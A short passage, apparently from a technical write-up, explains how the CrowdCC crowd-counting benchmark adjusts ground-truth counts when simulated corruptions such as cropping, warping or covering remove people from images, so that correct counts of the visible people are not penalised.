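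Simulated corruptions can also make labels wrong by removing what the label describes. Seven of the 23 corruptions in CrowdCC crop, warp or cover parts of the picture, so Hasan and Peng subtract the people who are no longer visible from the correct count. Over these seven corruptions, the median share of people removed was 9.4%. Without that correction, a network that counted every visible person correctly would have been penalized for missing the others.
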